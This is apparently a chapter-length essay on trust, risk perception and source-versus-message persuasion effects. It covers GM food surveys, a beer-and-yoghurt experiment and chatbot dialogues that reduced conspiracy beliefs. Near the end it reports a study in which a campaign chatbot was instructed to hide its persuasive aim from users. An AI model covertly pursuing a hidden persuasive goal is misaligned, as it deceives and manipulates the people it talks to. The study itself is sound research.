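If trust substitutes for knowledge, experts should rely on it least. In *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007) asked 375 laypeople and 46 experts to judge 20 uses of nanotechnology and three other applications. Laypeople saw more risk than experts did, and laypeople with more trust saw less risk, as the hypothesis predicts. But confidence in government agencies was also an important predictor of perceived risk among experts.

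Forty-six experts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result makes sense. A chemist may know how a particle behaves in the laboratory without knowing whether factories will filter it out of their waste water. Whether they do depends partly on the agency that inspects them, so she can use her trust in that agency to judge the part of the risk that her knowledge of chemistry doesn't cover.

This survey also shows why averaging people's ratings of each hazard can mislead. When Siegrist and colleagues compared the average ratings of the applications, perceived risk depended on trust in agencies and on how dreadful people found each application. In their analysis of individual laypeople's answers, trust, perceived benefits and general attitudes to technology predicted perceived risk.

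People who know little about a technology can base their judgements on things other than trust. Simons, Zimmer and colleagues (2009) concluded in *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology* that favourable views of the technology rested on hope and fascination, and that people saw little risk because they had no vivid, frightening pictures of what could go wrong. One bad news story could change such views, whatever people thought of the regulator.

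### Hardwig's argument for deference

Whether people do rely on trust is a separate question from whether they should. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, a philosophical paper about relying on other people's knowledge, argues that a layperson who defers to experts is usually being reasonable. His argument has five premises:

1. Some questions take long and systematic inquiry to answer, and people who have carried out that inquiry are less likely to be wrong than people who have not.
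2. A layperson has not carried it out. She may lack the training or the ability to do so, and she may be unable to assess the expert's evidence or even to understand it.
3. She can still have good reason to believe that the expert has carried it out.
4. Good reason to believe that someone else has good reason to believe a claim is itself a good reason to believe it.
5. Nobody can investigate everything she believes, and anyone who tried would end up with crude and untested opinions.

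Deferring to experts is therefore often reasonable, and thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A resident near the leaking barrels cannot interpret a soil sample, but she can find out that geologists drilled on the site and that other geologists accept their methods. If she overrules them after an evening's reading, she is relying on worse judgement than theirs.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Hardwig defends it by arguing that if it were false, nearly everything that people in a complex society believe would be irrational, and the more the society discovered, the less rational its members would become. He adds that experts depend on one another in the same way. His example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

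Hardwig thinks that a layperson's reason for believing an expert is not evidence for the expert's claim, because the case for the claim is no stronger once she learns that the expert has one. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, disagrees and counts her reason to trust the expert as evidence for her. Almassi's view seems closer to how people ordinarily use the word "evidence". Learning that geologists have tested the soil adds nothing to the geologists' case, but it should make the resident more confident that the soil is clay. If Almassi is right, trusting a source and responding to evidence differ less than calling trust a substitute for knowledge suggests.

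Hardwig states several of the argument's limits. A layperson may refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to her than to another expert, who could check the work. When the best experts disagree, she has no rational way of choosing between them and should suspend judgement if she can. She can also be wrong about who the experts are. Questioning them will expose only the obvious frauds, and asking other experts means depending on those experts instead. People most need the argument in disputes about hazards, but it is least useful there because such disputes often involve all of these problems at once.

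### Shared values as a guide to competence

A more serious objection is that people may trust an expert because they think he shares their values, which gives them no reason to believe that he has done the work, as Hardwig's third premise requires. In Twyman and colleagues' study, students gave extra weight to advisers who shared their values, even though shared values had nothing to do with accuracy. If people trust a regulator mainly because they think it shares their values, they may defer to it when it is wrong.

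Shared values have some bearing on the exceptions Hardwig allows. An official who cares about the residents' wells has less reason to hide a bad result from them, so shared values can be a rough guide to honesty. They are a poor guide to competence, and a resident who wants to know whether the official is right would do better to ask who else has checked his figures.

Hardwig also restricts his argument to claims that evidence can support. Evidence can bear on whether solvent will reach the wells, so the residents have good reason to listen to a geologist about that. Whether a small chance of contamination is worth tolerating to save the cost of a cleanup depends on what the residents care about. A geologist has no special authority there, and residents who want someone to decide for them have good reason to choose a person who shares their values.

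## Whether trust causes acceptance or follows from it

A resident near the leaking barrels may accept the agency's plan to leave them in place because a geologist she trusts recommends it. Or she may have opposed digging them up from the start, perhaps because trucks would use her road for a year, and come to trust the geologist because he agreed with her. She trusts him and accepts the plan in both cases, so researchers who survey her only once cannot tell which came first. Advice to build trust in order to win acceptance assumes that trust comes first.

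### Two accounts and two tests

The causal account usually holds that trust lowers perceived risk, which in turn increases acceptance. Rousselière and Rousselière (2009), in *On the Impact of Trust on Consumer Willingness to Purchase GM Food*, call this the most common interpretation of the link between trust and acceptance of GM food. The associationist account holds that trust, perceived risk and acceptance all express a general attitude to the technology. Someone repelled by the idea of altering food's genes, for example, will tend to call GM food risky, refuse to buy it and distrust its regulators.

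The accounts differ in what they predict for two tests:

| | Causal account | Associationist account |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment raises trust and changes nothing else | Perceived risk falls and acceptance rises | Acceptance stays about where it was |
| Researchers compare people with the same general attitude | People with more trust are still more accepting | Trust and acceptance are almost unrelated |

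It is hard to design the experiment so that it changes only trust. Telling people that a food regulator inspects every factory twice a year may raise their trust in the regulator, but it also gives them a reason to think the food is safer, and either could increase acceptance. Comparing people with the same attitude is much more common because it needs only a survey, but the results are harder to interpret than they seem.

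### Holding attitude constant

Suppose that a survey about GM food finds that trust in the regulator and acceptance correlate at 0.60. General attitude to the technology correlates with trust at 0.80 and with acceptance at 0.70. If trust and acceptance had nothing to do with each other except that both reflect general attitude, they would correlate at 0.80 × 0.70, or 0.56. That leaves only 0.04 of the observed 0.60 unexplained. The partial correlation, which is the correlation between trust and acceptance with attitude held constant, rescales this remainder to allow for how much trust and acceptance still vary among people with the same attitude:

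```
partial correlation = (0.60 − 0.80 × 0.70) ÷ √((1 − 0.80²) × (1 − 0.70²))
                    = 0.04 ÷ 0.43
                    = 0.09
```

Trust accounted for 36% of the variation in acceptance (0.60 squared) before the adjustment, and for less than 1% among people with the same attitude. The associationist account predicts this drop, but the drop does not prove that the account is correct.

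The main difficulty is that trust may affect acceptance through attitude. Suppose people hearing about GM food for the first time trust the food agency not to allow anything harmful, so they form a favourable attitude and therefore accept the food. Here trust causes acceptance, yet the predicted correlation is again 0.56 and the partial correlation is again close to zero, because controlling for attitude removes the effect that trust has through it.

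The attitude and acceptance questions may also overlap. If the first is whether GM food is a good thing and the second is whether shops should sell it, many people will treat them as nearly the same question. Holding one answer constant then removes much of the variation in the other that the researcher wanted to explain.

Small changes in the correlations can also change the result considerably. If attitude and acceptance correlated at 0.60 rather than 0.70, the partial correlation would be 0.25, and the same survey would seem to support the causal account. Even at 0.70, a partial correlation of 0.09 among 300 people has a margin of error from just below zero to about 0.2.

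### Surveys on GM food

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, compared the two accounts using three sets of data on British attitudes to GM food. Rousselière and Rousselière, who list the sample as 296 people from a national survey, say the study compared ordinary correlations with partial ones. Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that trust in regulation was an expression of how acceptable people found GM food, not a cause of it.

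They also tested whether the affect heuristic extends to trust. This heuristic is the habit of judging how risky or beneficial something is by consulting a general good or bad feeling about it, called affect. Affect accounted for a large part of what perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability had in common. That fits the associationist account well, although people might have acquired a bad feeling about GM food from years of distrusting the firms and ministries behind it. Rousselière and Rousselière summarize the results as supporting the associationist account without completely ruling out the causal one, and data of this kind can hardly show more.

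Poortinga and Pidgeon (2006), in *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality*, consider at least three approaches to trust, including the associationist view, value similarity, and the division of trust into several dimensions. Rousselière and Rousselière take two findings from this paper and a related article, which they say used a sample of 396 people in Norwich. Most people were ambivalent about GM food, but those with strong views interpreted events, and decided whom to trust, largely in line with those views. The associationist account may therefore describe committed supporters and opponents better than it describes ambivalent people, who have less of an attitude for their trust to express.

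Rousselière and Rousselière analysed answers from 12,320 people in the European Union in late 2005. They modelled willingness to buy GM food jointly with trust in five kinds of organization, without assuming that either caused the other. After they adjusted for age, education, politics, country and other characteristics, willingness to buy still correlated with trust in scientists (0.22), public authorities (0.19) and industry (0.16), but not with trust in consumer or environmental groups. They suggest that a more general attitude to biotechnology may underlie both trust and willingness to buy.

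Their results also show why this method cannot establish whether trust causes acceptance or follows from it. People who trusted industry were 14% more likely than average to be willing to buy GM food, and people willing to buy it were 14% more likely than average to trust industry. The two figures have to match because each compares the number of people who both trust industry and are willing to buy GM food with the number expected if trust and willingness to buy were unrelated.

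In their data, trust in industry and trust in environmental groups correlated positively, at 0.25, which fits poorly with the associationist account. If people's trust in organizations mainly expressed their attitude to GM food, those who trusted industry should have tended to distrust environmental groups, which campaigned against GM food. Some people may be readier to trust organizations of any kind. However, the question asked people to pick trusted sources from a list, and the same pattern would appear if some people ticked more boxes than others.

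### Beer, yoghurt and three sources

The experiment by Frewer and colleagues varied the source at random, which a survey cannot do. Scholderer, one of the three researchers, describes it in the dissertation *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe* (2004). In June and July 1999, interviewers recruited about 350 shoppers in malls in each of four countries: Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. Half regularly drank beer and half regularly ate yoghurt. All had heard of genetic modification. The interviewers turned away anyone who gave gene technology in food the lowest score on all three opening questions, which asked whether it was bad or good, whether it was foolish or wise, and whether the shopper was against or for it.

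Each shopper then saw four beers or four yoghurts, one of them genetically modified. The modified beer was cheap and took less energy to brew, and the modified yoghurt was fat-free and smooth without additives. Some shoppers also received a one-page leaflet about the modified product, others received a four-page brochure that set out the arguments on both sides and what each side stood to gain, and a control group received neither. The leaflet or brochure carried the name of the European Commission or of one of two fictitious groups, a European Association of Industry and a European Association of Consumers. Afterwards, the shoppers rated the risks and benefits of GM food and the expertise and trustworthiness of the source.

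Frewer and colleagues found that the information had little effect on shoppers' attitudes, whichever kind they received, and that their opinion of the source contributed very little to any change. But attitudes to GM food predicted trust in the source. The researchers concluded that trust was not driving perceived risk, and that people were judging the source's motives by their existing attitudes.

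Scholderer compared how much prior attitude and the name on the leaflet each contributed to the ratings of the source. He reports that, on average, prior attitude explained 7% of the variation in perceived expertise and 10% in perceived trustworthiness, compared with 4% and 6% for the name. His figures for the four countries show a smaller gap, averaging about 6% for prior attitude and 3 to 4% for the name. In Denmark, prior attitude explained four times as much variation as the name, while in Italy the two were about equal.

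This is better evidence for the associationist account than a survey, because the interviewers measured attitudes before the shoppers saw any source. The researchers had also invented the association, so trust in it could not have shaped anyone's existing attitude to GM food. However, a shopper may have distrusted industry in general for years, disliked GM food for that reason, and then given a low trust rating to an unfamiliar body with "industry" in its name. Her attitude would predict her trust in the association, even though her distrust of industry had produced that attitude.

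The experiment shows that people who liked GM food less also thought less of the source. Scholderer calls the result a boomerang effect, meaning that arguments in favour of GM food damaged the credibility of whoever made them. The experiment does not quite show such damage, because nobody rated the sources before reading and the control group had no source to rate, which leaves no earlier or neutral rating for comparison.

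The failure to change attitudes is also weaker evidence against the causal account than it seems, because the experiment barely changed trust. If the name on a leaflet explains about 5% of the variation in trust, the two correlate at about 0.22. If trust in turn has a moderate effect of 0.3 on attitudes, the name should correlate with attitudes at 0.22 × 0.3, or about 0.07, which is about half a percent of the variation in attitudes. An effect that small could go undetected even among the 1,203 shoppers who received information. The experiment shows more clearly that, in practice, replacing an industry body's name with a consumer organization's on a leaflet about GM food barely changes acceptance, whichever account is correct.

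The experiment also took place during a heated European dispute, among people who had already heard of the technology. Their attitudes before and after the experiment matched very closely, even in the control group. People meeting a technology for the first time would have no settled attitude to shape their trust, and trust might have much more influence.

### How much there is to explain

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist of risk, doubted that trust mattered much. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) writes that trust explains about 10% of the variation in perceived risk in most studies. He argues that large surveys make such a link statistically significant without making it important. Michael Siegrist had reported a much stronger link in 1999, but he had measured both trust and perceived risk by asking people how far they agreed with a series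 of statements. Sjöberg thinks the shared format produced much of the correlation, because people who tend to agree with statements will do so on both scales. He reports that a later study of his own confirmed this.

Explaining 10% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. At that level, about 60% of people with below-average trust would see above-average risk, compared with about 40% of those with above-average trust. A regulator would notice that difference, but trust would still leave most disagreement about risk unexplained. For comparison, Sjöberg says the leading model of the time, based on how new and how dreadful a hazard seemed, explained about 20%.

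The 10% figure may also be too low, because people do not answer single questions very consistently. If only 60% of the variation in each rating reflected what people thought and the rest was noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.3. Similar question formats raise the estimate and noise lowers it, so the real figure probably lies between Sjöberg's and Siegrist's.

Sjöberg's alternative came from interviews in two small Swedish communities that had voted against further studies for a nuclear waste repository. Some interviewees did not distrust the industry, experts or authorities, but still did not want the waste. Sjöberg suggested that they doubted whether science knew enough. Someone can believe that an expert is honest and well trained, but also that nobody yet knows what the waste will do in ten thousand years. He found that perceived risk was more closely related to this belief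 in the limits of science than to distrust of experts or organizations. Sjöberg and Wester Herber (2008), in *The importance of epistemic concerns and perceived antagonism*, again call the evidence for social trust weak, and add another factor, the belief that the parties have opposed interests and goals.

The evidence for these factors is correlational too. A person who dislikes nuclear power may readily believe that it has unknown effects, just as she may readily distrust the people who run it. Sjöberg makes this point about dread, which he thinks is probably a consequence of perceived risk rather than a cause. His objection also concerns perceived risk, and the residents in those two communities show that acceptance can depend on other things.

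The usual reply to Sjöberg is that an average across hazards hides a lot of variation, which he concedes. In the flood survey, for example, trust in local government was related to perceived risk for floods but not for climate change. Siegrist takes the same position in his critical review and extends it to differences between groups of people. This view is more plausible than a single figure for everything, but it makes the causal account harder to test unless researchers say beforehand where trust should matter. The best-known attempt to do so, Siegrist and Cvetkovich's hypothesis about knowledge, has not held up well.

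Siegrist concedes much of the critics' argument about causation. He acknowledges that most studies of trust are surveys, which provide limited information about causation, and the Swiss test of his own model was also a survey. He asks for more experiments on whether trust influences people's attitudes to a technology or results from them. Frewer and colleagues had run an experiment on this question eighteen years earlier.

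### Measuring the same people twice

Pauer and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so their replication cannot show whether trust or perceived risk changed first. *The impact of trust and risk perception on the acceptance of measures* addresses acceptance more directly, in a study of German-speaking Switzerland at the peak of the first COVID-19 wave in March and April 2020. It found that how researchers measure trust is crucial to the result, which further complicates any comparison of the two accounts.

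Studies that question the same people more than once can give better evidence of whether trust causes acceptance. Pauer and colleagues cite one by Visschers and Siegrist, in which people's trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident predicted how they responded to it. Because this trust was measured before the accident, it cannot have been a reaction to it. But an existing attitude to nuclear power might have shaped both people's trust and their response.

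To rule this out, researchers have to hold the earlier attitude constant. Suppose that trust in the first survey correlates at 0.60 with acceptance in the first survey and at 0.50 with acceptance in the second, and that acceptance in the first survey correlates at 0.80 with acceptance in the second. Earlier acceptance could account for nearly all of the 0.50 correlation. People who were accepting at the start mostly stayed that way, and they had more trust to begin with, which alone would produce a correlation of 0.80 × 0.60, or 0.48. With earlier acceptance held constant, the standardized effect of earlier trust on later acceptance is (0.50 − 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.60²), or about 0.03. Repeating the calculation from earlier acceptance to later trust would show which better predicts changes in the other.

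*Communication About Micropollutants in Drinking Water* combines repeated measurement with an experiment. In Zurich in 2013, researchers told people about traces of potentially harmful substances in their tap water, presenting the information differently to 12 groups, and asked about risk and trust before and afterwards. How people felt about the information was the critical link between reading it and changing their view of the risk. This supports the idea that feelings shape judgements of risk, but these feelings were reactions to what people had just read, whereas the associationist account is about attitudes they already hold.

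### What a communicator can do

If trust causes acceptance, a food agency that wants people to accept a safe product should try to earn their trust by publishing its inspection results, admitting mistakes and explaining whose interests it puts first. That trust would also make people more likely to accept an unsafe product, so an agency that becomes good at earning it also needs someone outside the agency to check its decisions.

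Under the associationist account, the same effort might improve the agency's reputation among people who already like the product, but it would not win over those who dislike it. The agency would do better to address what they dislike. Many Europeans in Gaskell and colleagues' study saw no use for GM food. A more open regulator or a popular spokesperson would not change that, but a cheaper or healthier product might. A label that lets people avoid GM food might also help. Enlisting a trusted organization could even do harm. Scholderer warns that credible organizations risk their credibility if they publicly endorse arguments that most people reject.

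Trust probably has its greatest influence before people have made up their minds about a technology, when they have little to go on except what they think of those responsible for it. If an agency starts to build trust only after a dispute has broken out, people may judge it by which side it seems to be on.

An agency can get some idea of why people distrust it by asking the same people how much they trust it on several hazards. If they trust it on food poisoning and pesticides but not on GM food, their low trust on GM food may well come from their opinion of the technology. But the agency may also have handled GM food badly, and it should check that before blaming the public's attitude. If they distrust it on everything, including hazards nobody has strong feelings about, the problem is more likely to be the agency itself.

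## How much the messenger counts against the message

An agency that wants residents to accept leaving the barrels in place could look for a spokesperson they trust more or drill more boreholes to offer them better evidence. To find out which would change opinion more, a researcher has to have each source deliver each version of the message. Hovland and Weiss varied the source but not the facts, so their results show how much a name can matter but not how much difference better evidence would have made.

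### A two-by-two example

Suppose 400 residents read a statement that the solvent will not reach their wells, and then rate how acceptable it would be to leave the barrels where they are, from 0 to 100. The statement comes from either the company or a university geologist, and it cites either one borehole or three. Random assignment puts 100 residents in each of the four groups, whose average ratings are:

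| | One borehole | Three boreholes |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 40 | 44 |
| University geologist | 50 | 54 |

Changing the speaker adds 10 points and changing the evidence adds 4, so the researcher reports that the messenger matters more than twice as much as the message. A colleague then repeats the experiment with a larger difference in evidence:

| | One borehole | Thirty boreholes and five years of clean well tests |
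|---|---|---|
| Company | 40 | 56 |
| University geologist | 50 | 66 |

The speaker still adds 10 points, but the evidence now adds 16. Both researchers are right about what they tested. The speaker might again matter more if someone compared the geologist with a company convicted of hiding an earlier spill. Any claim that one matters more therefore holds only for the range of sources and evidence in the experiment.

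Percentages of variance have the same problem. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20, the speaker explains about 6% of the variation in the first experiment and 5% in the second, although the speaker's effect is 10 points in both. The share explained by the evidence rises from 1% to 13%.

The effect of better evidence may also depend on who presents it. If residents ignored any evidence from the company, the company's two averages in the second experiment would both be 40, while the geologist's would still be 50 and 66. Better evidence would then raise the geologist's average by 16 points and leave the company's unchanged, so the average effect of 8 points would not be accurate for either speaker.

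In an experiment reported in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional person sought health advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or the general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT. The advice, on cholesterol and chest pain, was either what most people would expect or accurate but surprising. For chest pain, the expected advice was to seek emergency care at once, and the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. The table gives the share of variation that each factor explained, after setting aside what the other factors explained.

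| | Source | Expected or surprising advice |
|---|---|---|
| How credible the advice was | 3% | 3% |
| Whether the person should follow it | 1% | 5% |

Participants rated surprising advice as less credible, by about the same amount whether it came from the nurse or from a machine. The drop was larger for advice about chest pain (0.48 points on a five-point scale) than for advice about cholesterol (0.20 points).

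Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message may matter more than the label on its source. However, they varied how well the advice fitted people's expectations, and rejecting accurate advice because it is surprising is not a response to evidence. Participants also saw the three sources as fairly similar, on average rating all of them above the midpoint for competence and benevolence. A distrusted adviser, such as a company selling a heart drug, might have produced a larger source effect.

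### The elaboration likelihood model

In a 1986 book, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out the elaboration likelihood model, which they used to try to predict when the messenger and the message will each matter. Elaboration means thinking about the arguments in a message. How much people do this depends on their motivation, which is affected by things like whether the outcome affects them, and on their ability, which includes knowledge and time. In the model, the source can influence people in different ways depending on how much they think.

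When people give a message little thought, they may judge it by its source. A resident who half hears a geologist on the car radio may accept his conclusion because geologists generally know about soil. The number of boreholes behind his conclusion hardly affects her judgment, because she hasn't considered them. Petty and Cacioppo call this the peripheral route to persuasion.

When people think carefully about ambiguous evidence, its source can bias how they interpret it. For example, one borehole that shows clay may or may not be typical of the site. The resident may assume that the geologist chose a representative spot if he reports the result, but suspect that the company drilled where it expected to find clay if the company reports it. In the trust, confidence and cooperation model, social trust similarly influences how people judge a manager's record.

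When people think carefully and the evidence is clear, their judgments should depend mainly on the arguments, a process called the central route to persuasion. Thirty boreholes across the whole site leave less room for suspicion about where the company drilled, and a bad argument should fail even if a trusted geologist makes it.

In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman had students hear a case for a compulsory final exam. The arguments were strong or weak, and came from either a national commission led by a professor or a high-school class. The quality of the arguments mattered more than the source when the exam was due soon enough to affect the students themselves, but less when it was ten years away. The sources and arguments were the same in both cases, so which matters more depends on the audience as well as on the range of sources and arguments tested.

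The source of a message can influence even careful readers. *Label Over Logic* (2026) reports that labels marking comments as human- or AI-written biased people's judgements of fallacious reasoning, and that familiarity with AI did not seem to protect them.

The model's flexibility is also a weakness. Because it can explain a strong source effect, a weak one or a biased reading of the arguments, researchers can test it properly only if they establish beforehand how much their audience will think and how ambiguous the evidence is.

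### Estimates from many experiments

Wilson and Sherrell (1993) averaged the results of separate studies in a meta-analysis, *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*. They found that changing the source explained 9% of the variation in persuasion on average, and that replacing a non-expert with an expert explained 16%. These correspond to correlations of 0.3 and 0.4. But the 9% average covers only studies that reported significant findings, so it leaves out weaker results and overestimates the typical effect.

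*The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 data sets from 4,502 people, including any without statistically significant results. Each study compared a credible source with one that was not credible, and measured attitudes at least twice after the message. The average difference in attitudes was 0.35 standard deviations immediately after the message and 0.21 at the later measurement, about two weeks later on average. Source credibility explained about 3% of the variation in attitudes at first and about 1% later.

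The averages conceal large differences between audiences. The table gives the effect in standard deviations.

| Prior attitude to the topic | Knowledge of the topic | Immediately | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low or moderate | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No | High | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Yes | Low or moderate | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Yes | High | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The source at first explained about 12% of the variation among people with no prior attitude and little knowledge, but only a little over 1% among people with both a prior attitude and more knowledge. Knowledge made a significant difference only among people without a prior attitude. The elaboration likelihood model instead predicts that people who lack knowledge will rely more on the source whether or not they already have an attitude. Kumkale and colleagues reason that an existing attitude is an even easier shortcut than the speaker's reputation.

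This supports the idea that trust has most influence before people have made up their minds. It may also help explain why surveys of familiar hazards find little sign that people substitute trust for knowledge, since most respondents already have an attitude to pesticides or nuclear power. But Kumkale and colleagues inferred people's knowledge and attitudes from the topic rather than measuring them. They assumed, for example, that people had no attitude to a fictitious product but did have one to gun control. They also excluded studies in which participants had not noticed the intended difference in credibility. Their figures therefore reflect a clear contrast between sources, and the effect is likely to be smaller when a press office is choosing between two respectable officials.

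An average source effect doesn't measure the effect of content, but some of the studies that Kumkale and colleagues list allow a partial comparison. In two experiments from 1966, James McCroskey varied the source of speeches on capital punishment and on federal control of education, and also whether the speech included evidence. The source effect averaged 0.35 standard deviations across the four comparisons without evidence and 0.21 across the four with evidence. This fits the idea that people depend less on the speaker when they have something else to judge by, but the pattern was uneven. With evidence, the source effect was much smaller for federal control of education in one experiment and larger for capital punishment in the other. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3, so the pattern could easily be chance.

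### Arguments against a party leader's position

Political scientists have tested whether knowing where one's own side stands makes people deaf to arguments. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes an experiment by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand with more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden in 2020. According to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, written by two of the researchers, each person gave an opinion on 5 of 24 policy issues. Before answering, they saw one of the following:

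- their party leader's position
- a message with arguments and evidence against that position
- both
- neither

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand used a two-by-two design to test whether loyalty to a leader stops people from processing opposing evidence. If it does, a message that contradicts the leader should have less effect on people who also see the leader's position. For example, some Trump voters read that the CIA had found waterboarding seldom produced reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump supported waterboarding. The leader's position moved opinion towards the leader and the message moved it away, but the message had a similar effect whether or not people knew the leader's position. The researchers conclude that people treated the two as separate pieces of information and combined them.

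Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, found that the results were reproducible and held up under several additional checks. But the original experiment presented the leader's position without the justifications that partisan media would normally supply, and different arguments might have produced different results. The leader was also not the person making the argument, so the experiment shows that a rival cue does not block evidence, but not that people accept evidence from a speaker they distrust.

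Information may weaken the party cue in some settings, although in Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's experiment the two had separate, additive effects. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* describes two large experiments suggesting that knowledge of a policy helps voters move beyond party loyalty.

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues more broadly in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that people on opposite sides of an issue generally move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they receive the same information. If supporters of a waste site rate it 70 out of 100 and opponents rate it 30, a safety study might move both groups up by 5, to 75 and 35. The gap is still 40 points and most opponents are still opposed, so an expert at a public meeting might conclude that the study had no effect. The deficit model's failure to end disputes over nuclear power and GM crops therefore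 does not show that people ignored the experts, who may have moved both sides a little from very different starting points. Coppock's evidence comes mostly from survey experiments, in which people read what researchers give them, and the small effects found there may be even smaller when people can choose not to read.

### Factual dialogue with chatbots

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether information can change beliefs, because believers often distrust the official sources that contradict them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, proposed that corrections seem to fail because they are too shallow and too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and different people believe the same theory for different reasons. A chatbot can respond in detail to the evidence each person cites. According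 to the Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, among 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, those who discussed it with a chatbot told to argue against it reduced their belief by 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A check of a sample of the chatbot's claims found 99% of them true.

Conspiracy believers may have listened to the chatbot because they considered a machine more neutral than a human official. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this with 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, describing the same kind of chatbot to some as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the change in belief did not depend on which they thought they were talking to. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues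 (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that the chatbot reduces belief in health conspiracies despite being recognized as AI, which would mean that being known as AI makes it less persuasive.

Boissin and colleagues' result shows that the effect does not require an AI speaker. The speaker could still matter, because many people would consider both an AI tool and a human expert competent. Someone who believes the government is hiding evidence of aliens might respond differently to the same facts from a chatbot with a government logo.

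Another experiment, *Just the facts*, compared eight versions of the dialogue among 1,297 people, and the effect held up across most of them. With about 160 people per version, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between two versions. Summarizing this line of research in a study of its own, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, writes that the effect comes mainly from the factual content of the chatbot's replies.

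Experiments have produced seemingly conflicting results on whether an AI label makes a message less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared policy messages attributed to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody, and found that the AI label did not make them less persuasive. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that people often rate the same content as less persuasive when it is labeled as AI-generated. Part of the explanation may be that people can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still be influenced by it. In one study from the survey, telling people that an AI had written some advice lowered the perceived competence of the source but not their intention to use the advice. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in another study people were more willing to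 act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but not once they knew which advice came from the AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a fact about the speaker that mattered a great deal. They had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot acting for a campaign. It behaved identically for everyone, and only the notice that people saw on the screen differed:

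| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label added almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group, including those who saw no label, recognized that they were talking to an AI. The instructions showed which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had been told to hide its aim. People who read them found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, argued against it more in their minds, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. In terms of source credibility, the notice mainly gave them a reason to doubt the chatbot's trustworthiness, and this halved the chatbot's effect.

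The remaining 6.3 points suggest that even people who knew they faced a covert persuader took some notice of its arguments. But the experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so some of the shift could have come from answering the same questions twice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also picked issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive.

### Which versions of the claim survive

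Most of the audiences in these experiments took the evidence into account rather than judging only the speaker. Partisans moved against their own leader's position, and conspiracy believers changed their minds after a few minutes of detailed rebuttal. There is no good evidence that the source generally counts for more than the content, because no experiment has sampled the full range of sources or content.

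The claim that the messenger matters is more convincing when limited to new hazards. When people know little about a technology and have no attitude to it, a credible source substantially affects their first opinion. About half of that effect fades within weeks, so an agency relying on a popular spokesperson needs to give people reasons they will remember after they forget who was speaking.

The claim that the messenger matters more than the message may also hold for the choices communicators usually face. A press officer can change the speaker in an afternoon, but can change only the wording of the message that quickly, because the evidence is limited to what geologists have already found. When the content can vary so little, the speaker could easily matter more. With a year and a drilling budget, the agency could gather new evidence and change the content more substantially.

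These findings concern people who have already read or heard the message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, and they note that in a real campaign people could ignore the chatbot or leave sooner. If residents throw away the company's letters unopened, results from thirty boreholes will not persuade them, and a laboratory experiment that makes everyone read the letter will underestimate how much the name on the envelope matters. Most of the experiments also measured opinions on policies or beliefs about past events, not willingness to tolerate a hazard. Trials of messengers on climate change and vaccines come closer to measuring that.

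## Unexpected messengers on climate and vaccines

If the company that left the barrels warned nearby residents to stop drinking their well water, most would probably believe it at once, because nobody expects it to issue a warning that invites lawsuits and a cleanup bill. The company would be an unexpected messenger, a speaker whose message runs against the interest, party or group that the audience assigns to them. Researchers have tested such messengers mainly on climate change and vaccines in the United States, where opinion on both divides along party lines.

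### Interest, party and resemblance

People who advise finding an unexpected messenger often mix up three kinds of speaker. A speaker against interest stands to lose something if people believe him. A speaker against party contradicts his own political side, though he may lose nothing by it if he has retired from politics. A speaker who resembles the audience shares its values or background, and his message need not surprise anyone. A farmer who tells other farmers that a pesticide is safe resembles his audience, but if he wants to keep using it, he is not speaking against his interest.

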